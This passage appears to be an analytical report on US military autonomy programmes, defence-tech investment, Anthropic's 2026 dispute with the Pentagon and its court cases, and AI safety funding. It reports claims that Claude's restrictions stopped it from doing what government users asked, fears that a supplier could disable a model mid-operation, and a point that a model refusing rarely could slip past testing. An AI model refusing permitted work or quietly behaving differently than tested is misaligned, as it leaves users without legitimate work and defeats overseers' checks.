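The idea also had support in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed a bill that included its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) attributes that proposal partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to a rescue near the Strait of Hormuz, where an uncrewed boat made by the Texas start-up Saronic helped save the crew of a downed Apache helicopter.

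A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their schedule appears in a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

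| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's purchasing and other powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The command needs legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass any, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The October date is also the first day of fiscal year 2028, so other offices will have to spend whatever Congress approves for 2027. Companies hoping to sell to the command will depend on budgets that nobody has proposed yet.

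West and Strasiser describe the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and cost. They want it to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does on each attack or defence. The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, doesn't mention testing or human judgment. Directive 3000.09 covers both separately, so the omission doesn't change the rules, but it suggests that the command's first general will be promoted for results on speed, scale and cost.

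Suppliers also help decide what the military will want later. At the same event, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will identify the kinds of warfare and the technologies that the armed forces need to master. Its directors include Palmer Luckey of Anduril, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Luckey and Musk both lead companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they are unlikely to conclude that it needs less of what those companies make. However, they know the technology well, and the announcement gave the project no power to award contracts.

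### Anduril's agreement with the Army

The recent defence start-up contract with the highest potential value is the Army's agreement with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion. Tech Times reports that the agreement's main purpose is to use Anduril's Lattice software across the Army's counter-drone operations.

Anduril's Lattice software connects sensors and weapons that would otherwise work separately. When a radar or camera detects something in the sky, Lattice combines that report with others and classifies the object. It can then pass the target to a jammer, gun or interceptor. Anduril advertises that Lattice can move from detection to a decision faster than people could. Whether Lattice is part of an autonomous weapon depends on whether the Army has a soldier pick each target or only watch the software do it.

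Other companies can connect their sensors and weapons to Anduril's Lattice software through a published interface. During an Army exercise called Flytrap 5.0 in the spring of 2026, companies that had never used Lattice connected their products within hours. This lets the Army buy a better radar from another company without replacing the whole system. But as more equipment depends on Lattice, Lattice itself becomes harder to replace. Anduril gains from opening Lattice to other firms' hardware much as the owner of an app store gains from other people's apps.

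Much of the software that assigns interceptors to incoming drones could also, with different sensors and rules, assign drones to attack targets such as trucks. The counter-drone agreement therefore lowers Anduril's cost of moving into more controversial work, whether or not the company plans to do so.

### Counting the investment

Investors put a record amount into defence start-ups in 2025, but published totals for that year range from $9.6 billion to $49.1 billion. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*, reports the highest total, from the data firm PitchBook, and a middle one from CB Insights. Tech Times cites the lowest, from Crunchbase, another data firm. For the first half of 2026, Protego Ventures, an Israeli firm that invests in such companies, counted $40.8 billion worldwide, although The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Israel's defense-tech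 reaches record $40.8b. in funding*, attributes the whole sum to Israel.

| Who counted | Period | Total | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | 2025 | $49.1 billion | Defence and dual-use firms, even if their main market is civilian |
| CB Insights | 2025 | $17.9 billion | Defence and dual-use firms, by its own classification |
| Crunchbase | 2025 | $9.6 billion | Military, national security and law enforcement start-ups |
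| Crunchbase | January to May 2026 | $14.6 billion | The same |
| Protego | January to June 2026 | $40.8 billion | Military and dual-use firms |

Most of the gap comes from including "dual-use" companies. A company that makes satellites for farmers and armies may count in full, even if armies buy only a tenth of them. Under a definition this broad, much of the technology industry could qualify.

Protego's report assigns 24 percent of the funding to autonomous systems, including drones, boats and ground vehicles, and 14.4 percent to weapons and munitions. Those shares would be about $9.8 billion and $5.9 billion, or $15.7 billion together, which is close to Crunchbase's $14.6 billion. The totals may be close partly by luck, since Crunchbase's count ended a month earlier and it sorts companies differently. Still, about $15 billion is a much better estimate of what investors put into drones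 and weapons in early 2026 than $40 billion is. Even the $9.8 billion for autonomous systems would include funding for many unarmed machines.

All three data firms recorded a rise in funding in 2025, by about 80 percent in PitchBook's count, about 145 percent in CB Insights' and at least 150 percent in Crunchbase's. In Crunchbase's longer series, funding reached $3.9 billion in 2021 and then stayed between $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion a year until 2024. The broad counts had shown tens of billions in those years, so most of that money seems to have gone to companies that also had civilian customers. Investors did not put much more money into firms built mainly for the military until 2025, three years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

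A few large deals account for much of the growth. In May 2026 Anduril raised $5 billion, about a third of the total Crunchbase counted in those five months. Its $2.5 billion round in June 2025 was 26 percent of Crunchbase's total for that year, but only 5 percent of PitchBook's. Without Anduril, Crunchbase's figure for the five months in 2026 would be $9.6 billion, still as much as for all of 2025. Protego also found that investors were making fewer, larger deals.

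Investment deals are smaller in Europe than in the United States. CB Insights counted 100 European deals in 2025, worth $2.48 billion, and 155 American deals, worth $14.2 billion, so the average was about $25 million in Europe and $92 million in the United States. A start-up with $25 million can develop a good drone, but it may struggle to build a factory that produces tens of thousands. That could become a serious handicap if, as PitchBook analyst Ali Javaheri expects, companies compete next on how much they can manufacture.

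### Do signed orders support the valuations?

Investors doubled their valuation of Anduril from $30.5 billion in June 2025 to $61 billion in May 2026. New contracts could explain the increase if the company signed enough of them, and the Army agreement is the obvious candidate.

If the Army spent the whole $20 billion evenly over ten years, which is about the best case, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year. If investors value the company at ten times its yearly revenue, that income would account for $20 billion of its valuation, or about a third of the total. At five times revenue, it would account for a sixth. These estimates are too generous because the agreement includes existing orders and the Army had committed only $87 million at the start.

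The calculation means that Anduril's investors are paying mostly for something other than the Army agreement. It doesn't prove that the company is overpriced, because Anduril has many other customers. Those who invested $5 billion received roughly 8 percent of the company. To triple their money, they would need it to be worth $183 billion. Even at a valuation of ten times revenue, that would require yearly sales of about $18 billion, more than the $16.9 billion that the Pentagon wanted for buying uncrewed systems from every manufacturer under Drone Dominance. Investors who arrive this late often accept a smaller return, but doubling their money would still require about $12 billion in yearly sales at the same multiple.

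Anduril announced the $5 billion round on 13 May, three weeks after the Pentagon published its request for Drone Dominance, which also suggests that investors may have had the budget in mind. Talks with investors probably began before the request, and outsiders don't know what either side assumed about the budget. Still, anyone who bought shares in May expecting $53.6 billion of drone spending had reason to be less confident in November. If start-ups received all of the Senate's additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group every year, it would support $30 billion of company value at ten times revenue. Half of Anduril's valuation would account for all of that, leaving nothing for other companies such as Saronic, which investors had already valued at $4 billion in early 2025.

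Investment and orders can be compared more directly in Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post, the number of active Israeli defence start-ups rose from about 150 to 350 in 18 months, and the army has adopted technology from more than 100 of them in operations. Defence, space and quantum companies raised about $846 million in the first half of 2026. Yet the defence ministry's research directorate reported 1.08 billion shekels of orders for defence start-ups in 2025, down from 1.22 billion the year before. That averages about 3 million shekels, or around $1 million, for each of the 350 companies. Some must sell far more, and many must be relying almost entirely on investors' money.

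The fall in orders may be temporary, and Israeli companies can sell abroad. But orders fell even though the army was at war, founders had just served in it, and customers could test a product the same week. If start-ups can multiply there while orders shrink, rising investment elsewhere is weak evidence that armies are buying more.

Jason Saltzman of CB Insights expected 2026 to be the year when companies had to show investors that they could turn funding into large-scale production. Anduril is trying to do so with Arsenal-1, a factory of 5 million square feet near Columbus, Ohio, for drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. A company that has built a factory on this scale has a stronger reason to look for foreign buyers, accept thinner margins, or lobby for the next budget, because an idle production line still needs rent, maintenance and staff, whereas an unused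 software licence costs almost nothing.

Investors also need a way to get their money out. In the past a start-up could hope that an arms maker would buy it, but few arms makers could afford Anduril at $61 billion. Its owners will probably have to sell their shares on the stock market, where the company would publish its revenue and orders every quarter. Investors would then learn fairly quickly what supports the valuation.

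### The pension savers behind the funds

Venture firms get some of their money from pension funds, so a teacher's savings can help fund a targeting software company that the teacher will probably never hear of.

Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* reports that more than 180 pension funds have invested in companies developing what campaigners call high-risk AI. The underlying analysis, by the research group Empower with Open MIC and two other organisations, also identified 32 private companies whose generative AI the military uses or could buy. These groups want investors to take military AI more seriously as a risk, and their categories are broad. Generative AI for the military includes software that drafts memos, and "high-risk" covers more than weapons. The count of pension funds shows that the owners of military AI include many institutions that serve teachers and hospital staff, but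 it doesn't show how much each fund invested.

Pension funds can refuse to own certain companies, but these exclusion rules work better for old-fashioned arms makers than for frontier labs. A fund that excludes companies earning more than 5 percent of their revenue from weapons would almost certainly exclude Anduril. OpenAI would have passed in 2025 even if its whole $200 million Pentagon award had counted as weapons revenue, because the award's ceiling was only 2 percent of its annual sales. A rule based on what a company's software does in an attack would cover more companies, but the fund would need to know how the military uses the software, and sometimes even the supplier doesn't know that.

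A pension fund that changes its mind about a listed company can sell its shares the next day. When it invests in a venture fund, it usually promises its money for ten years or more and leaves the choice of companies to the managers. If it wants to exclude autonomous weapons, it has to negotiate that before it signs, perhaps years before the start-up exists. A company that began by making camera drones for farmers could later sell an armed version to an army, and the pension fund would still own its share of the company.

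## 2026: Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic turned down a contract term that would have let the Pentagon use its Claude models for anything the law allows. The government responded by labelling the company a national security risk and ordering federal agencies and military contractors to drop it. The case is the best evidence so far of what a frontier lab can lose by restricting military use. But the evidence is unclear, because two courts disagree about why the government acted, and Anthropic grew so fast during the dispute that any losses are hard to see.

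### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company with approval for classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every department contract to buy AI services.

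Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for the military was already looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. That objection could lapse as models improve. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights, however good the model is. A promise to stay within the law did not reassure the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A rule that was tolerable when an analyst had to read each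 file could permit much more surveillance once a model can read all of them.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had never affected a government mission. If both statements are right, dropping the exceptions would have changed nothing immediately. But intentions can change while a contract is in force, and each side wanted the final say over future uses.

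The contract barred "lethal autonomous warfare", while Anthropic's public statements refer to "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons more broadly than either phrase does, so the two sides could easily have disagreed later about whether Claude was allowed to help run an air-defence system.

### The breakdown in February

From December to early March, Amodei held polite private talks with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanging emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. Meanwhile, newspapers reported the disagreement, and Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies.

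On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the Act would have treated Claude as indispensable even though the designation would have treated it as too dangerous to use.

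Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Defence officials believed he was playing to Anthropic's staff and to engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. They feared that this would make other AI companies harder to deal with, and thought he should have walked away more quietly. He may have had recruitment in mind, since many AI researchers dislike work on autonomous weapons. That wouldn't make his reasons insincere, but it means refusing had a possible commercial benefit as well as a cost.

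President Trump responded in a post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI had signed its own agreement.

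The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the Pentagon and OpenAI. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

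### The government's case

The Pentagon's argument starts with an officer's need for software that works in the middle of an operation. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which decided the appeal against the company, says these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. An officer can't predict every request a model will refuse, and the next version may refuse different ones.

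Michael set out the risks in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during combat, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected to a statement by Anthropic's leaders at a meeting in December. By his account, they said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander facing incoming missiles may not have time to call.

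Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record say the company raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

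Supporters of the Pentagon add that a company can decline military business, but should not take the business and keep control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that judges have given too little weight to the uncertainty such control creates for commanders. The Pentagon also had a practical reason to go further than cancelling a contract, because other companies had built Claude into products they sold to the military. Axios describes the designation as a blunt tool but arguably the best one available for removing Claude from those products.

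Anthropic disputed the technical claims. The military uses a separate version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic says it can't see users' prompts, change the model or shut it down once it is installed. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in the California case. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it completely replaces the old one. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

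These answers address the fear of a remote off switch fairly well, but they address concerns about future versions less well. Testers would notice a model that openly refused to plan a strike, but one that refused once in several thousand requests could pass every trial. But any lab's model could behave this way, and the Pentagon's own lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left trust in the company as the only difference between Anthropic and other labs.

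### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the laws give him different powers. Companies must also challenge designations under the two laws in different courts.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
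| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost 2–1 on 25 September |

Section 3252 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military networks through foreign suppliers. In early March, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out that the government had never publicly used it against any company. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure, and that nothing in the record explained which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

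Lin had already suspended the government's actions on 26 March. In August she struck down the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, since it is free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to the penalties that went beyond switching to another supplier. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply them, had kept negotiating after the designation, and were later discussing how agencies could use Mythos, the company's newer model.

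The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law, which Congress passed in 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Katsas and Rao thought this was enough to create a risk that the company would deny the military some of the product's functions. They also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

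Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate deception, not an honest supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

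The wording of the laws can explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other. Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, a question that didn't depend on either law.

Lin found a causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for years while the Pentagon praised its work and gave it a top-secret clearance. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas and Rao found no causal link. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they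 point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won a Pentagon award in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he rejected the term.

The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the terms and publicly criticised the Pentagon. The memorandum's complaint about the press is good evidence for Lin's view. But it is hard to believe that the Pentagon would have blacklisted a company that criticised it and then signed. If the refusal caused the blacklisting, other AI companies can say what they like as long as they accept the terms, but if the publicity caused it, they might be able to refuse quietly and lose only the contract.

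On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also repeats its claim of retaliation and says it should have had a chance to respond before the designation (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority had held that any such error was harmless because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, answered it and still lost.

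The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on the court's reversal of panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, a fairly small number to predict from. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies, and to defence contractors for their other business.

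### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's clause and negotiated additional wording. Hegseth's January rule covers every new AI contract, so the Pentagon's agreements with xAI and Google should also allow any lawful use. So should the classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business that The Next Web mentions. Some of these companies may have negotiated additional wording too.

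| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, through its contract, but without seeing how the military used Claude |
| OpenAI | No independent control of such weapons where the rules require human control | OpenAI's monitoring software and security-cleared staff, and the Pentagon |
| xAI, Google and others | Any lawful use, under the January rule | Mainly the Pentagon, unless the company negotiated a role |

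Anthropic's contract was stricter than OpenAI's, but Anthropic was less able to check whether the government followed it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but only the government could read them, and the software couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets for an autonomous drone, Anthropic might never have found out. OpenAI is more likely to notice such a use but has fewer grounds to object, because its contract allows much of what Anthropic's forbade.

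In the leaked post, Amodei called the safety measures that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on "safety theater" and accused both of lying about them. He wrote it a few hours after Anthropic lost its Pentagon deal to OpenAI, and later said that it did not reflect his considered views. A more substantial criticism is that OpenAI's models may still find and rank targets for a person to approve. The any-lawful-use clauses that xAI and Google accepted allow lethal autonomous weapons, since American policy does.

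Acting in their personal capacities, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March and refiled it in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people from large AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Signing a court document against a customer one's employer wants takes more nerve than signing an internal petition, so the small number of signatories is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed. Unlike the Google staff who protested against Maven, these employees were helping a competitor, and they did not stop their own employers from selling to the Pentagon.

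The Washington case drew 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one, from Thayer, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations and a group of investors. The trade associations had commercial reasons to help, because their members reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships and feared similar treatment. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), one of these associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called the September ruling "troubling" because it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

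### The companies that gained

Smaller suppliers benefited quickly. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that military officials began asking Smack Technologies, a defence AI company with 19 employees, for demonstrations and faster work. Smack and another start-up, EdgeRunner AI, described a surge of meeting requests and calls from investors who had previously shown no interest. Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure military networks, also reported a large increase in demand. It can profit whichever AI company replaces Claude, because any replacement needs access to those networks.

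The companies themselves reported this interest, and it may not lead to contracts. Still, the dispute gave investors a new reason to back small military AI firms. The Pentagon had just shown that it might drop its main supplier over a usage policy, and a company that sells only to armed forces has little reason to adopt such a policy.

The large rivals took over most of the work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude by 10 September. He said military users of the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying that the change had gone well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four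 hours of work on government systems, but blamed the difference more on the limits of those systems, such as their lack of AI agents, than on the models.

Michael also said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading company changes so often. Having several suppliers protects the military from a bad model or a bankrupt company, but it also weakens the bargaining position of any lab that wants restrictions. In February the Pentagon would have needed months to replace Claude, but it could now switch to another supplier's model that is already installed.

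### The June memorandum

On 5 June Trump made parts of the Pentagon's position general policy in the national security memorandum NSPM-11. It directs agencies to write contracts that "ensure" no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially change it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Under that reading, a supplier could not have an off switch at all. The Next Web describes the rule as a ban on doing these things without the government's prior approval, which would let a supplier keep an off switch but require permission to use it.

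Anthropic might already have met this condition, at least for models it had delivered, since the evidence in California was that it could not interfere with them. OpenAI could have more trouble. Software that only monitors military use should be acceptable, but if it can also block requests, an agency could argue that OpenAI has the ability to prevent use. The rule may therefore push suppliers towards written limits with no technical enforcement.

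Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this is aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. One refusal may not count as a pattern, and it is unclear how many would.

An agency that ends one of these contracts for convenience doesn't blame the supplier and generally pays for the work it has done. If the agency terminates for default, it blames the supplier, which may have to cover the extra cost of a replacement and will find later contracts harder to win. A lab that tries to enforce a restriction could therefore end up worse off than one that never sold to the military.

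The memorandum also limits the government, barring national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, though The Next Web notes that it doesn't define these terms. The ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't address Anthropic's objection, which was about surveillance that the law might permit.

### The price of refusing

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million. In February 2026 the company's run-rate revenue was about $14 billion, so the full amount equaled 1.4 percent of a year's revenue, or 0.7 percent a year over the agreement's planned two years. The Pentagon had obligated only about $2 million at signing. If only the agreement had been at stake, refusing would have cost Anthropic nearly as little as leaving Maven cost Google.

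The designation threatened much more. Anthropic told the California court that, if the full set of measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. Here is how the sums compare, with $3 billion as an illustrative figure for "multiple billions":

| What Anthropic could lose | Amount | Share of $14 billion (February) | Share of $47 billion (May) |
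|---|---|---|---|
| Money obligated at signing | $2 million | 0.01 percent | 0.004 percent |
| The agreement's full ceiling | $200 million | 1.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Revenue at risk, as claimed in court | $3 billion | 21 percent | 6 percent |

On these figures, the punishment could have cost Anthropic 15 times as much as the entire contract was worth. The shares in the last row are rough because run-rate revenue differs from revenue for the year. Anthropic also had a reason to estimate its losses high, since it had to persuade a judge that it was being harmed.

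Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar yearly contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. The switch resulted from Trump's order to all agencies, and it shows that a disagreement about military use can affect customers who have no part in it.

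Anthropic faced the greatest danger if companies took Hegseth's post literally. Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and also does business with the military, so a ban on all commercial activity would have cut Anthropic off from hardware it needs to operate. Axios counted more than $60 billion of investment at risk. With a hypothetical 2 percent chance that the ban would destroy the company, investors' expected loss would have been $1.2 billion, six times the contract's ceiling.

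That danger shrank once lawyers became involved. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other work, or even as a general tool to write software for a military system. When the Washington judges refused to suspend the other designation in April, they described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. By September, however, Anthropic said the label had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

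Meanwhile the company's run-rate revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, probably mostly because businesses wanted what Claude could do. The $33 billion increase doesn't show whether refusing the Pentagon's terms lost Anthropic sales or gained it some through good publicity. Without the dispute, the increase would have been $36 billion if the dispute had driven away $3 billion of sales, or $30 billion if it had attracted $3 billion from admirers. Nobody outside the company could tell from the total which of these had happened.

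Lin's order also protected Anthropic for most of that period. From 26 March the government could not enforce Trump's ban or Hegseth's instruction to contractors, so the growth is weak evidence of what would have happened under the full punishment. Measuring the effect would require comparing customers who hold defence contracts with similar customers who don't, before and after February, and Anthropic presumably has those figures.

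Before its share sale in November, Anthropic had to describe the dispute to investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Anthropic also said that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to avoid lawsuits later, so the warning isn't a forecast. But demands for extra protection are a plausible lasting cost, because a bank that builds its systems on Claude might reasonably want compensation if the government forces it to switch.

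Anthropic went public while the section 4713 designation was still in force. It raised about $81 billion, roughly 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, and ended the first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors were willing to buy shares in a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted, though they may have paid less as a result. If worries about the government lowered the price by one percent, shareholders lost about $17.5 billion, almost 90 times the agreement's ceiling.

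## Who has paid for AI safety work, and how much

The main foundations that fund AI safety gave about $570 million in 2025, mostly for research on general-purpose AI. This figure doesn't include weapon testing or sales that companies lose because of their usage policies. By comparison, Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion in November 2026.

Governments and the AI labs also fund safety research. The labs probably spend the most, but outsiders know the least about their budgets.

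### Foundations

The AI safety field was tiny until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

The most useful current count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly, updated the count on 1 November and says many of the numbers are best guesses.

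| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Published grants for 2025, an announced plan for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A staff member's post, then a target since taken offline |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | For 2026, the most it plans to give, including to other causes |
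| Astralis Foundation | no yearly figure | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | A mixture |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 72 percent of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so the field could shrink drastically if the couple changed their minds.

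The 2026 total is probably too high, because Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not only AI. By November its public database listed about $287 million in grants for the year from the two funds that Manifund counts. The database leaves out at least three large awards: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these gives about $527 million.

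The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of them. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so research on model safety will get only part of the money. Using the smaller sums for Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation instead of the ones in the table lowers the 2026 total to about $1.26 billion, which is still more than double the 2025 figure.

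Some of the money also appears twice. Moskovitz, for example, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants as well as funding Coefficient. Adding what research groups receive would count more money twice. The safety non-profit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million of commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose giving is already in the table.

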